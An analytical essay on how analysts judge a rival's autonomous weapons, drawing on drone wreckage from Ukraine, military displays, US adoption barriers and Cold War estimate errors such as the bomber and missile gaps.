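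### Inside the Lancet

Wreckage is firmer evidence of what a weapon contains than a sales brochure. The Lancet-3, a Russian loitering munition with a warhead of one to three kilograms, has destroyed Ukrainian armour and artillery, some of it Western. For *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts*, Faragasso examined public images of downed and dismantled Lancets for the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group. He found a Czech electric motor popular with model-aircraft hobbyists, whose logo the Russians had sometimes taped over, and a Swiss navigation unit that resists jamming. The only Russian component he could identify was the power source, though the Lancet's manufacturer says it makes the airframe and camera itself.

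One dismantled Lancet also contained a Jetson TX2, a small computer from the American company Nvidia for running neural networks inside a machine. DSIAC's *AI at the Edge*, an enthusiastic write-up of the module, says it will power "a self-driving car, or a selfie-capturing quadcopter". The module shows that the Lancet can analyse video on board, but a designer might use that ability to steady the picture, to follow a vehicle that the operator has chosen, or to choose the vehicle.

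Faragasso describes the module in more than one way. He writes in his key findings that it lets the drone "autonomously seek and track specific objects". Later he calls the AI capabilities "purported" and writes that Russian designers can program such a module to spot possible targets and pass the information to a ground operator. He also describes a crew of two and an operator who controls the drone in flight. Either account could be true of the same hardware, depending on its software.

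Ukrainian officials noticed that Russia's Lancet strikes came while its reconnaissance drones were operating nearby. This suggests that people usually found the target first and then sent the Lancet to it, though it does not rule out some autonomy in the last few seconds of flight.

Jetson modules have since turned up in many Russian drones. Ukrainian military intelligence found one in the V2U, an attack drone that Russia has used near Sumy, on a carrier board from a Chinese company. Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone* reports that the V2U's engine, optics and satellite navigation were also Chinese, and that it reportedly picks its own targets by image recognition. UNN's *The GUR confirmed Lancet debris during a Russian attack* reports that Ukrainian investigators who examined a newer Lancet and a drone called the Scalpel identified 62 electronic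 components, most of them foreign, and mentioned a similar module in a version of the Geran-2, a long-range attack drone of Iranian design.

As the module becomes standard equipment, investigators learn less from finding one. The American V-Bat needs a computer from the same family, and so do many civilian robots. Here dual-use technology adds to the difficulty that secrecy already causes, because a purpose-built military targeting chip would at least show what its designers intended.

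### A drone with no antenna

On 6 July 2026, Russian Molniya drones attacked the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, and one of them killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Kramer reported in The New York Times that the drone hit a wall while trying to navigate toward a petrol station. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) calls these the first civilian deaths that Ukraine has documented from a drone with an experimental autonomous targeting system.

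The evidence that the Molniya chose its own target is much stronger than the evidence for the Kargu-2. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the newspaper's investigation, reports that Ukrainian experts found cameras in this and similar wrecks but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The drone that killed the civilians was flying in a group of about six, and none of them was transmitting radio signals. So nobody on the ground could have been watching through its camera and steering it.

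That alone would not make it an autonomous weapon, since a cruise missile can also fly to fixed coordinates without a pilot. Further evidence came from the memory of the drone's Jetson Orin module, which the Russians had not encrypted. The experts found images of terrain that the drone used to stay on course, and code that they said showed the kinds of object it had learned to recognise and attack. The investigators concluded that an operator programs the drone to fly to a place such as a petrol station, where it looks for something such as a propane tank and dives at it.

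A person therefore chose the petrol station, and the drone was supposed to choose the tank. The wreck also gave rare evidence of how well the drone performed. According to The Insider, its makers had trained it to recognise propane tanks, but it failed to get round a building on the way. It killed three people but did not hit the tank.

The evidence warrants some caution because it comes from one side in the war. Ukrainian officials showed reporters two other Molniyas with Nvidia modules inside, and the newspaper's article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the civilians. But Ukraine had described similar finds before the attack, and the absence of an antenna is easy to check. In July, TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian Molniya drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* stressed that no independent laboratory had publicly confirmed the chip, but by late August reporters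 had photographed the modules.

According to Ukraine, Russia had been testing such drones over Zaporizhzhia since May, but the fullest evidence came only because some of them failed to explode. Investigators may not be so lucky again. Encrypting the memory would have hidden the code and the terrain images, the most revealing things in the drone, and an observer would have known that nobody was flying it but not what it was searching for.

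Ukraine's own experiments have been no easier to follow. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) cites a New Scientist report in which a Ukrainian manufacturer confirmed that its autonomous drones had killed two Russian soldiers about two years earlier. The company had sent ten quadcopters toward the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered. The claim rests on the manufacturer's word, and the journal qualifies it with "if true". According to Meduza, Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, has said that Ukraine is also testing drones in Crimea that select their own targets. Western readers, whose governments arm Ukraine, learned of the Bakhmut test only about two years later, so a rival's tests could stay secret for at least as long.

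### How often the drones succeed

The best performance figures concern navigation and come from Ukraine. In March 2025, *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimated that autonomous navigation led to three to four times as many successful strikes. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a Carnegie Endowment study, cites fuller figures from the same research, in which AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones that reached their targets from roughly 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. A threefold or fourfold gain fits only the top of the starting range, because a rise from 10 to 70 percent would be sevenfold.

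AI guidance modules can be cheap. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, provides AI guidance for $300 per drone. CSIS found that software could recognise a target from about a kilometre away in combat and two kilometres in ideal conditions, up from 300 metres. The low price and longer range help to explain why armies want the technology.

In most of these attacks a person picks the target and the software guides the drone through the last stretch, where jamming or the horizon would cut the pilot's signal, so the figures are not success rates for autonomous weapons. Steckler adds that the strikes still have low precision. A drone that reaches a tank's position but misses the vulnerable part of the tank could be counted as either a success or a failure. No comparable public figure exists for drones that choose their own targets, such as the Molniya.

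Wreckage is a biased sample. An attack drone that works destroys itself and most of the evidence, while one that crashes or fails to explode is left for investigators to examine. A defender who judged Russian targeting software only from intact wrecks would therefore underestimate it. Counting hits might make the software look better than it is, because human pilots would have guided some of the drones that hit.

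The number of human pilots is a useful check on progress in autonomy. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 and was still recruiting, according to Steckler, even though autonomous technology had become easier to get. Both sides also fly a growing number of drones connected to human operators by fibre-optic cable, which can't be jammed. An army that expected software to replace pilots soon would have less need of new pilots or cable-controlled drones.

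Steckler goes further and writes that "all unmanned systems still require at least one human pilot". This fairly described the millions of drones that Russia and Ukraine build each year. But his study came out in August 2026, the same month as the investigation of the Molniya, which could not receive commands in flight. A specialist who had interviewed people with experience on the ground in Ukraine could miss an experimental programme that was already killing people.

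### Parades and swarm flights

Analysts can learn things from a wreck that its owner wanted to keep secret, whereas a parade shows them what the owner wants them to see. Soviet air displays misled American observers during the Cold War. At its parade in Beijing on 3 September 2025, the PLA showed combat drones and very large uncrewed undersea vehicles, many of them on lorries and trailers. Analysts could estimate range or payload by measuring the hulls and wings, but they could learn almost nothing about autonomy, because a drone on a lorry isn't operating. They also couldn't tell from a single example how many the PLA had.

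Russia's promotion of a newer Lancet, Izdeliye-53, is a similar case. It comes in a four-tube launcher that can fire several drones in quick succession. The Russian government claimed to have used Izdeliye-53 in combat, but Faragasso reported some months later that nobody had found evidence of this. The launcher was real, but images of it could not show whether the drones could coordinate an attack.

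Swarm flights look more convincing because the drones are in the air. Chinese state media have broadcast film of them, and the US Army conducts its own. On 16 September 2026, an Army sergeant photographed drones synchronising before a swarm flight at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, during Scarlet Dragon 26-3, an exercise of the XVIII Airborne Corps. The photograph is on the Council on Foreign Relations website. An analyst in Beijing could conclude from it that the corps had the drones and was practising with them.

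It would be much harder to tell what the drones were computing on board. Civilian light shows fly thousands of drones in formation along precomputed routes, and from the ground this looks like cooperation. A real test of a swarm would involve jamming its links, shooting down a few drones or moving the targets, then checking whether the rest adapted. A military has little reason to publish film of such a test, especially one that went badly.

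People in the industry are sceptical about drone swarms. Swarming drones in Ukraine can share information to map their surroundings, but at least one pilot is still in charge, and Steckler calls the technology immature and vulnerable to jamming. In January 2026 the head of The Fourth Law, a company that sells autonomy technology, described the state of swarming as "overstated".

A scored competition is better evidence than either kind of show. In the first phase of Drone Dominance, a Pentagon programme with more than $1 billion in contracts at stake, the Ukrainian company SkyFall and its British partner scored 99.3 out of 100, more than ten points ahead of the runner-up. Their drone, the Shrike 10 Fiber, trails a fibre-optic cable to its pilot. Foreign analysts could learn that American companies were behind in cheap attack drones and that autonomy was not necessary to win. However, the scores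 covered factors such as ease of use and speed of production, so they are little help in predicting who would win a contest between autonomous drones.

### When it pays to show a secret weapon

*Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), by the political scientists Brendan Green and Austin Long, analyses the choice a state faces when it has a military capability its rival does not know about. Revealing the capability may deter the rival or make it more cautious, but it also lets the rival prepare, which reduces the capability's value in a war. A state therefore has more to gain from revealing a weapon if the rival would find it hard to counter or if the state has other ways of doing the same job. It should hide a capability that is unique and that the rival could easily defeat once it knew.

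Much targeting software seems to belong in the second group, because fooling it can be cheap. Steckler recalls that US Marines got past an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees. Russian and Ukrainian troops already use inflatable decoys and cloaks that mask body heat. China is reportedly training soldiers in "counter-AI warfare", which includes corrupting an enemy's data and exploiting weaknesses in its algorithms. Ukrainians learned from the Molniya's code which shapes the drone looked for, and anyone who knows those shapes can disguise them or build false ones.

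Copying is also a danger. The United States reverse-engineered its LUCAS attack drone from Iran's Shahed, which Russia had used in great numbers in Ukraine, but the Americans still had to build the hardware. A rival that recovered unencrypted software could in principle run it the same day, although the software would have been trained to recognise that rival's own vehicles.

Vehicle detectors are common, however, so a state reveals little by admitting that it has one. Software is also easy to replace, and an army that can retrain its model every few weeks loses only a few weeks' advantage when an enemy works out how to fool the current version. Russia may have left the Molniya unencrypted out of carelessness, or because its engineers expected to replace the code before Ukraine could use it.

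On this reasoning, states should be willing to parade airframes and announce that they are autonomous, while hiding the training data, the error rates and the conditions in which the software fails. This fits what China and the United States have shown so far, though probably almost every state does the same with all its weapons. A state that wants to deter rivals cannot prove that its software works without revealing details that would help an enemy defeat it, so rivals have no good way to tell an honest announcement from a bluff.

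A cautious rival may then believe the bluff and overrate the weapon. It may equally dismiss a true claim as propaganda, or miss a capability that the owner hid. Displays and concealment can therefore cause a rival to overestimate or underestimate a weapon, but only overestimates lead to the fear that the argument about arming requires.

### How far a military can lag behind its laboratories

The United States has some of the world's best AI laboratories, but its drones are not correspondingly good. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, set out to explain why, drawing on his own service and on interviews with officials, engineers and people who had worked with drones in Ukraine. He sorted the obstacles into eight groups: technical problems, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration and human oversight.

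Replicator is his main evidence on bureaucracy. By its deadline in August 2025 the programme had delivered hundreds of drones instead of the promised thousands. Most were Switchblades, loitering munitions that cost about $100,000 each and had struggled in Ukraine, where most expendable drones cost under $1,000. Two officials from the programme blamed procedure. Replicator had no budget line, so it had to use the armed services' money and existing contracts. A committee of the services chose the aircraft, and separate offices then managed the Switchblade's airframe and warhead.

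His example of culture is more troubling for anyone who judges a military by its publications. In Iraq in 2006, the Army's 25th Combat Aviation Brigade paired Apache helicopters with drones from a unit called Task Force ODIN. The brigade's commander said success rates rose from 80 percent to as much as 95 percent. In 2014 the Army tried to build on this by pairing Apaches with the Shadow, an ageing reconnaissance drone. The Shadow took too long to launch and could not fly in weather that an Apache could handle. Some units deployed without their Shadows.

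The Army nevertheless kept the programme going until 2025, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. In 2021 it named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for its commitment to the pairing. The Army was still publishing papers that praised the pairing in 2024, months after announcing that it would end the programme. A Chinese analyst who relied on those papers would have credited the Army with a capability that its pilots avoided using.

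A weapon can need years of testing after its first flight before it is usable. The Navy ordered the MQ-8C Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, in 2012, and it flew the next year. The Navy did not clear it for operations until 2019, and in 2024 decided to get rid of it. In May 2025 the Pentagon ordered cuts of nearly 74 percent to the staff of its testing office and 80 percent to the office's budget. The cuts may bring weapons into service sooner, but they will also leave the Pentagon knowing less about whether those weapons work. Foreign analysts are unlikely to know more about that than the Pentagon does.

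The evidence for the other five barriers is more varied.

| Barrier | An example from Steckler's study |
|---|---|
| Technical problems | The best object detectors that fit on small onboard computers perform about 30 percent worse than laboratory versions |
| Politics | The Air Force has tried for over a decade to retire the Global Hawk drone, and congressional committees have repeatedly stopped it |
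| Industry | One manufacturer calls building drones in America "literally 100 times more expensive", because of limits on Chinese parts |
| Integration | In 2024 a warship captain facing Houthi attacks put off an AI software update, unsure about using it in combat |
| Human oversight | Pilots recall waiting five minutes for permission to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s, and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s |

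These are mostly anecdotes, several from unnamed officials, and Steckler was looking for obstacles, though he also reports successes. SpektreWorks, which has perhaps fifteen employees, won a $30 million contract for LUCAS in summer 2025, and the drone was flying in combat less than a year later. Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software, has also spread much further than autonomous drones. An official told a reporter that computer vision had raised the number of targets the system could process from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Anthropic's Claude raised it to 5,000. The lag between laboratory research and military use therefore varies, and an observer who judged it by Maven alone would badly overrate American drones.

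It is also unclear how much of this applies to China. Chinese companies have more than 80 percent of the world's drone market, and American manufacturers depend on China for batteries and rare earths, so the industrial barrier must be much lower there. The PLA has its own difficulties with command, according to its own newspaper, but outsiders have not been able to interview its pilots about the drones they leave behind. An analyst might underrate the PLA by assuming it is as slow as the Pentagon, or overrate it by assuming it is as quick as Chinese industry.

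The lag can also change. Before 2022, Ukraine took one to two years to test and approve an unmanned system, but it has since done so in as little as two weeks. One soldier told Steckler that if a drone does badly, "we simply stop using it". Steckler expects that a major war with China would lower most of the American barriers too, though shortages of parts and factories would remain. Even an accurate count of a military's autonomous weapons in peacetime could therefore be a poor guide to what it would have after a year of fighting.

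## Past misjudgements of rivals' weapons

Nobody outside the Chinese government can yet check an estimate of China's autonomous weapons against the true figure. Cold War estimates are easier to check because governments have opened many of their files from that period. Historians can compare what analysts believed about a rival's weapons with what the rival had, and see what the analysts' own government bought in the meantime.

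### The bomber gap

On 13 July 1955 American air attachés at the Soviet Union's Aviation Day display in Moscow counted 28 Bisons, new jet bombers that seemed able to reach the United States. US Air Force intelligence assumed that the Soviets had about twice that many. The next year the American intelligence agencies predicted in a National Intelligence Estimate, which sets out their joint view, that within four or five years the Soviets could have 500 bombers able to attack the United States. At one point the Air Force expected 600 to 800 Bisons.

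In the popular account, ten Bisons flew past, circled out of sight and came back with eight more, so the attachés counted the first ten twice. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* (Bird and Bird), a CIA collection on the period, reprints a more cautious chapter by the journalist Fred Kaplan. He reports formations of ten, nine and nine, and mentions the double count only as an unconfirmed theory. The Soviets may instead have flown every Bison they owned.

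The forecasts depended more on a calculation about the Bison factory in Moscow than on the display. Analysts took the factory's size from German reconnaissance photographs of the Second World War and worked out how many bombers it could build if the Soviets used its floor space efficiently. They then assumed that the factory would run two shifts, that production would speed up as it had at American aircraft companies, and that the Soviets would open a second factory, which they never built.

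Better photographs made the error worse for a while. In July 1956 a U-2, a new American spy plane, photographed 30 Bison bombers at an airfield near Leningrad. These were the entire fleet, but analysts multiplied 30 by the number of Soviet bomber bases, and the agencies went on to forecast more than 600 bombers by the mid-1960s. The Soviets built only 93 Bisons before closing the production line in 1963, and the aircraft lacked the range to attack the United States and fly home.

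CIA economists found the mistake by reading tail numbers. They saw Bisons with numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. They concluded that the factory built in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force believed, and that output was about half the official figure. The Air Force replied that the sample was too small.

Meanwhile the Air Force pressed for faster production of its B-52 bomber. The United States eventually built almost 750 B-52s and more than 2,000 shorter-range B-47s. The B-47 was already in service when the Bisons flew over Moscow, so popular histories can be only partly right in treating both fleets as a response to the imaginary Soviet one. The Air Force wanted the aircraft anyway, having concluded from the Second World War that money was better spent on bombers than on air defence, and the false estimate helped it to argue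 for them.

### The missile gap

The agencies gave up the large bomber forecasts soon after October 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, but they kept the underlying belief that the Soviets wanted a large nuclear force aimed at the United States. That November they estimated that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) by the end of 1962, or a year earlier with a crash programme. According to Kaplan, Air Force intelligence had essentially changed "bombers" to "ICBMs" and kept the number.

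The same month, the Gaither Committee, a panel of outside experts, warned President Eisenhower that Soviet missiles might soon leave American bombers almost defenceless. Its members could not have known how little evidence supported the forecasts.

The agencies later disagreed sharply with one another. The table compares some of their figures for Soviet ICBM launchers with the number that CIA analysts established afterwards.

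| Date | Joint view, February 1960 | Air Force, February 1960 | Joint view, June 1961 | Army and Navy, June 1961 | Joint view, September 1961 | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 35 | 35 | – | – | – | 4 |
| Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 50–100 | "a few" | 10–25 (in September) | 4 |
| Mid-1962 | 250–350 | 385 | 100–200 | 50–100 | – | 38 |
| Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 150–300 | 100–200 | 75–125 | 91 |

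The early figures were based on a small number of flight tests, guesses about factory capacity, and Soviet boasts. In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that his country had organised mass production of ICBMs, and by June CIA analysts had accepted this as fact.

In spring 1960 a working group went through about 95 places where the Soviets might have launchers and could confirm only one, the test range at Tyuratam. Two CIA officers, Edward Proctor and Roland Inlow, used American experience to work out what a force of 500 missiles would require. Inlow's estimate included up to 500,000 construction workers, but nobody had seen any sign of them. The Air Force thought the agencies were failing to collect the evidence.

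Bird and Bird describe the underlying problem as proving a negative. To show that the Soviets had not deployed ICBMs widely, the agencies had to look everywhere launchers might be. U-2 planes had covered only part of the country by May 1960, when the Soviets shot one down and the flights ended. That August, a Corona satellite brought back more usable film of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights had. In 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing.

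In September 1961, the agencies cut their estimate to 10–25 launchers in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, which the State Department has since published. They explained that the first Soviet ICBM was too cumbersome for wide use, and that Soviet leaders had probably decided around 1958 to buy few of them and wait for a better one. The new figure was still too high, but the forecast for mid-1963 was right. The Air Force dissented again, estimating about 50.

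Poor visibility clearly contributed to this error, since the estimates fell as the satellites covered more ground. Its effect on American arming is harder to judge. After Sputnik, the United States started or sped up about a dozen strategic attack programmes at once. Senators who had heard only the Air Force's figures accused Eisenhower of neglect, and John F. Kennedy made the missile gap a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign. Eisenhower resisted the pressure. He had asked an aide what had become of the earlier bomber gap, and the answer made him doubt the missile gap. By 1961, and probably as early as 1959, the United States was ahead in ICBMs.

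### The cybernetics scare

In the early 1960s, some American officials came to fear Soviet cybernetics, a research programme whose declared purposes were mostly civilian. Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines and living things, but Soviet enthusiasts stretched it to cover computers, artificial intelligence and the management of the whole economy through a national network of computer centres. The historian Slava Gerovitch describes the episode in *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (Baltic Worlds, 2009).

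The CIA set up a special branch to study Soviet cybernetics. On 15 October 1962 John Ford, who led the work, briefed Attorney General Robert Kennedy and other senior officials at the home of the defence secretary, until news of Soviet missiles in Cuba interrupted him. Five days later, at the height of the missile crisis, the presidential aide Arthur Schlesinger wrote to Robert Kennedy about an "all-out Soviet commitment to cybernetics". He warned that by 1970 self-teaching computers might control whole complexes of Soviet industries, and concluded that "we are finished" if Americans went on neglecting cybernetics.

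In 1964 the CIA reported that architects and engineers were drawing up plans for the network's Moscow centre. The institute that was supposed to design the network had no building of its own, and it had no computer until 1967, when it received a slow machine that it installed in a local high school. Its first "network" consisted of two computers. A 1966 CIA report identified 350 computer centres that might become nodes of a national system. Such centres rarely had more than one machine, and none belonged to a network.

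Gerovitch thinks the CIA's analysts confused the hopes of Soviet scientists with government policy. Soviet officials were sceptical, partly because automated planning threatened their power, and they delayed the scheme until it failed. The defence ministry was building its own network but refused to share it with the civilian economists.

The CIA also wrote a report in 1964 on Soviet artificial intelligence, relying mainly on published Soviet work. Its analysts judged Soviet research to be about as advanced as American research and likely to progress at least as fast. This may have been fair to the theory, since Soviet scientists included mathematicians as good as Andrei Kolmogorov. But the analysts also expected that Soviet engineers could probably build the equipment once the theories became designs, which was doubtful in a country so short of computers. They even took Soviet scientists'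 unusual freedom to discuss the subject as a sign of its importance to the regime. In 1966 the CIA reported that Soviet progress in cybernetics was accelerating.

The scare led to a review but no crash programme. President Kennedy asked his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, to compare the two countries' efforts, and Wiesner gathered a panel of experts. One of them, the economist Kenneth Arrow, thought that Soviet mathematical planning was no more than what American corporations were already doing. Herbert Simon, a pioneer of artificial intelligence who also took part, later recalled that the panel had dismissed the CIA's document as "a fairy story".

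From 1963, the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency steeply increased American military funding for artificial intelligence. The timing suggests that the scare may have contributed, but J. C. R. Licklider, who ran the office that paid for the work, had been interested in the subject for years. The scare made the word "cybernetics" politically suspect in America, and researchers who used it found it harder to get federal money.

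### Iraq's aluminium tubes

In 2001 Iraq was trying to buy large quantities of high-strength aluminium tubes. In April a junior CIA analyst proposed that the tubes were for centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium by spinning it at high speed, according to a newspaper investigation available as PeaceLink's *How the White House Embraced Disputed Arms Intelligence*. The CIA adopted the idea. The agency concluded from the size of the orders that Iraq was planning a plant with tens of thousands of centrifuges, the Institute for Science and International Security (2003) reported.

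Experts at the Energy Department's laboratories and the International Atomic Energy Agency disagreed. They thought Iraq more probably wanted the tubes for its declared programme to build short-range rockets. The State Department's intelligence bureau sided with the Energy Department. Administration officials played down both dissents before the war, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*.

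In an October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate, most US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. They argued that Iraq was paying premium prices for aluminium tubes, which suggested a special purpose. But Brookings' *Technical Difficulties* recounts that the Energy Department had asked an American manufacturer to quote for the same tubes, and the quoted price was higher than the one Iraq had negotiated.

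After the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, American searchers found no revived nuclear programme. The WMD Commission, an official inquiry, concluded that the judgement that Iraq had one "hinged chiefly" on aluminium tubes, and blamed the error on poor technical analysis (reproduced in OnTheIssues, 2005). The Senate Intelligence Committee had earlier found that the intelligence did not support the judgement (extracts in OnTheIssues, 2004).

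People often cite the tubes as a dual-use item, though both of the disputed uses were military. The case also fits poorly with a theory about arms races, because the United States responded by invading. It isn't clear that a better estimate would have prevented the war. According to PeaceLink, White House staff had heard about the Energy Department's doubts almost a year before officials began warning publicly of an Iraqi bomb.

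### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty that bans biological weapons and then expanded its work on them. Much of the expanded programme ran through Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that the government created in the 1970s. Its official business was vaccines and other medical products, and some of its institutes did make them. Equipment for growing and drying bacteria is useful for making both medical products and weapons.

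Western governments had suspicions about the Soviet programme. In 1979 anthrax killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk, a city with a military biological laboratory. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some eminent American scientists found this plausible. The US government publicly raised the possibility of a treaty violation in 1980. But Western agencies did not understand how large the programme was, or what part Biopreparat played in it, until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, said it had employed about 30,000 people. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, admitted the violation, also in 1992.

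This underestimate had little effect on the American arsenal. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969 and did not resume making them when it learned the truth. Instead, it pressed Moscow for explanations and inspections. With an accurate estimate in 1980, it would probably have spent more on vaccines and detectors.

Soviet officials made the opposite mistake about the United States. Alibek has said that he and his colleagues assumed the American renunciation was a lie, and that he changed his mind only after touring former American weapons sites in 1991. If he is right, a mistaken fear that a rival was hiding weapons helped sustain a very large arms programme for nearly two decades. This case fits the argument about fear better than any other here, but it depends heavily on one man's memory. Thousands of Soviet scientists and officers also had another reason to keep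 the programme going, because their jobs depended on it.

### Why analysts overrate and underrate rivals

Worst-case assumptions can do the most damage when people stop noticing that they are making them. The RAND Corporation, a think tank that advised the Air Force, got its estimates of Soviet missiles only from the Air Force and from Strategic Air Command, which ran America's bombers and had even higher figures. As a precaution, RAND's strategists checked whether their conclusions would still hold if the Soviets attacked with 150 or 250 ICBMs rather than the 500 in the estimates they had seen. Kaplan points out that they could not have known that some agencies expected only 50. The WMD Commission found a similar problem in the Iraq case. According to the Arms Control Association's summary, the commissioners thought it reasonable for analysts to begin by assuming the worst about Saddam Hussein,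 but faulted them for turning that assumption into a premise they no longer tested.

Institutional interest pushed estimates both up and down. The Air Force stood to gain from high estimates, because a large Soviet missile force would justify a large American one, which the Air Force would run. Senator Stuart Symington, the loudest critic of Eisenhower's missile policy, got much of his information from Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made the Atlas ICBM. The Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, produced the lowest estimates. Those estimates were the closest to the truth, perhaps partly by luck, since the head of naval intelligence had refused for years to believe that the Soviets had an atomic bomb. Interest did not always determine the judgement. Simon's panel did not declare Soviet cybernetics dangerous, although he remarked that doing so would have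 given American researchers in artificial intelligence all the money they could use.

Analysts also treated American plans and methods as a guide to Soviet ones. The figure of 500 bombers matched American studies of how many aircraft the Soviets would need to destroy a long list of American targets, and analysts assumed the Soviets wanted to destroy them. In a later *National Intelligence Estimate* in the State Department's collection, the agencies admitted relying considerably on "US analogy" to judge the accuracy of Soviet missiles.

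But comparison with the United States also helped to show that the missile gap was not real. Convair had found that an ICBM needed at least twenty test flights before it was ready for use, and by August 1958 the CIA had detected only six Soviet test flights. Lanphier concluded that the CIA must have missed some. CIA director Allen Dulles and his staff slowly came to believe that the forecast of a missile gap was wrong.

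Officers who expected to find missiles could explain away photographs that showed none. Strategic Air Command's intelligence staff gave briefings claiming that the Soviets were hiding ICBMs in barn silos and medieval monasteries. Saddam Hussein had run hidden weapons programmes in the past, and according to the Wilson Center's *The WMD Commission Report*, this led analysts to assume that he still had them. They did not ask what Iraq would look like if it had none. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors had found an Iraqi nuclear programme much larger than Western agencies had believed, so the analysts of 2002 were also wary of underestimating Iraq again.

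Analysts are sometimes right to read an absence of evidence as concealment. In 1980, the Soviets were hiding a huge biological weapons programme behind civilian institutes. Satellite searches could eventually settle the question of Soviet missiles, and by September 1961 the agencies had good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be. Satellites could not settle the biological question in the same way because they could not see inside a vaccine laboratory.

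More surveillance can make a rival's weapons activity appear to increase when it hasn't. American officials reported that Iraqi chemical weapons activity was increasing, but the Wilson Center explains that they had been flying over the sites more often and had more photographs of the same activity. Anyone who counts Chinese AI contracts or papers year by year could make the same mistake if their search methods have improved.

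### What the famous errors leave out

The bomber and missile gaps are famous because the agencies got them wrong. Few people remember that the analysts who badly misjudged one Soviet missile force correctly estimated the size of another. Their September 1961 estimate put the number of Soviet medium-range missile launchers, most of which threatened Europe, at 250–300. This was essentially their June figure, and new evidence strongly supported it, although it also showed that most of the launchers were at fixed sites, not mobile as the agencies had thought. In 1959, a panel of experts had also correctly estimated the weight of the Soviet ICBM and its warhead from test data.

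In *Watching the Bear*, the CIA's collection of essays on its Soviet analysis, a former American ambassador to Moscow writes that the agency's intelligence was "right more often than not". His view is some evidence, since he relied on that intelligence for years, but he wrote it for a CIA publication and does not count how often the agency was right or wrong. Nobody has a complete list of estimates, so nobody can calculate how often they were too high.

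The known cases probably include too few underestimates, because analysts can check a forecast of 500 missiles but may never learn of a secret laboratory they missed. Without defectors, Western governments might have learned the scale of Biopreparat's work much later.

American estimates of Soviet missiles were not always too high, either. In February 1962 the CIA's director, John McCone, told Kennedy that the newly corrected figures might be too low, according to a *Memorandum from Earman to Deputy Director for Intelligence* (1962). The forecast of 75–125 launchers for mid-1963 proved accurate, but the Soviets then built fast. They had 205–235 launchers in mid-1964, according to an estimate in the State Department's collection, and 1,527 in October 1972, according to a declassified paper on The Black Vault, a website that publishes government records. In 1974 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter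 accused the CIA of systematically underestimating Soviet missile deployments. The agencies' record in the 1970s was mixed. For example, they were roughly right about when the Soviets would field missiles with several warheads, but underestimated how quickly those missiles would become more accurate.

If false estimates had caused the American build-up, it should have slowed once the agencies corrected them. The evidence on whether it did is thin and mixed. Bird and Bird write that the corrected estimate gave the government a new basis for its arms purchases in 1962 and 1963. But when the White House adviser Carl Kaysen asked whether the planned missile force was too large because it was based on an exaggerated estimate, he had only limited effect, and officials still settled on 1,200 ICBMs. The account of Kaysen's question comes from Weapons and Warfare, a military history website that does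 not name its source.

President Lyndon Johnson believed the errors had been expensive, telling a gathering in 1967, "We were building things we didn't need to build." He was defending the cost of the space programme by arguing that satellite photographs alone had been worth the money, so he had a reason to make the earlier waste sound large. Still, he had seen both the estimates and the budgets, which makes his remark unusually direct evidence. It is also a little awkward for him, because as a senator he had led the January 1960 hearing at which Dulles had to defend his lower forecast.

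Kaysen also raised the risk that a large American force would encourage the Soviets to build more. The later growth of the Soviet force fits that fear. However, American agencies believed that Soviet leaders had wanted several hundred ICBMs from the start, and the Soviets had probably begun urgent work on second-generation missiles around 1958. Some of the growth would therefore have happened whatever the Americans did.

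### How closely the cases resemble autonomous weapons

The cybernetics scare is the past case most like judging Chinese research today, in both subject and method. American analysts read Soviet papers on artificial intelligence, found good science and ambitious plans, and overrated what the Soviet Union could soon build. Readers of Chinese research could easily make the same mistake. But they shouldn't be complacent, because China should find it much easier to turn theory into equipment. The Soviet Union could hardly supply its leading economic institute with a computer, while China makes most of the world's drones and can get suitable chips.

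Like Iraq's aluminium tubes, a Jetson module in a crashed drone does not by itself show what its buyers wanted it for. The Energy Department's specialists could compare the tubes with rockets that Iraq had declared, but an investigator examining a drone may need its software as well as the module.

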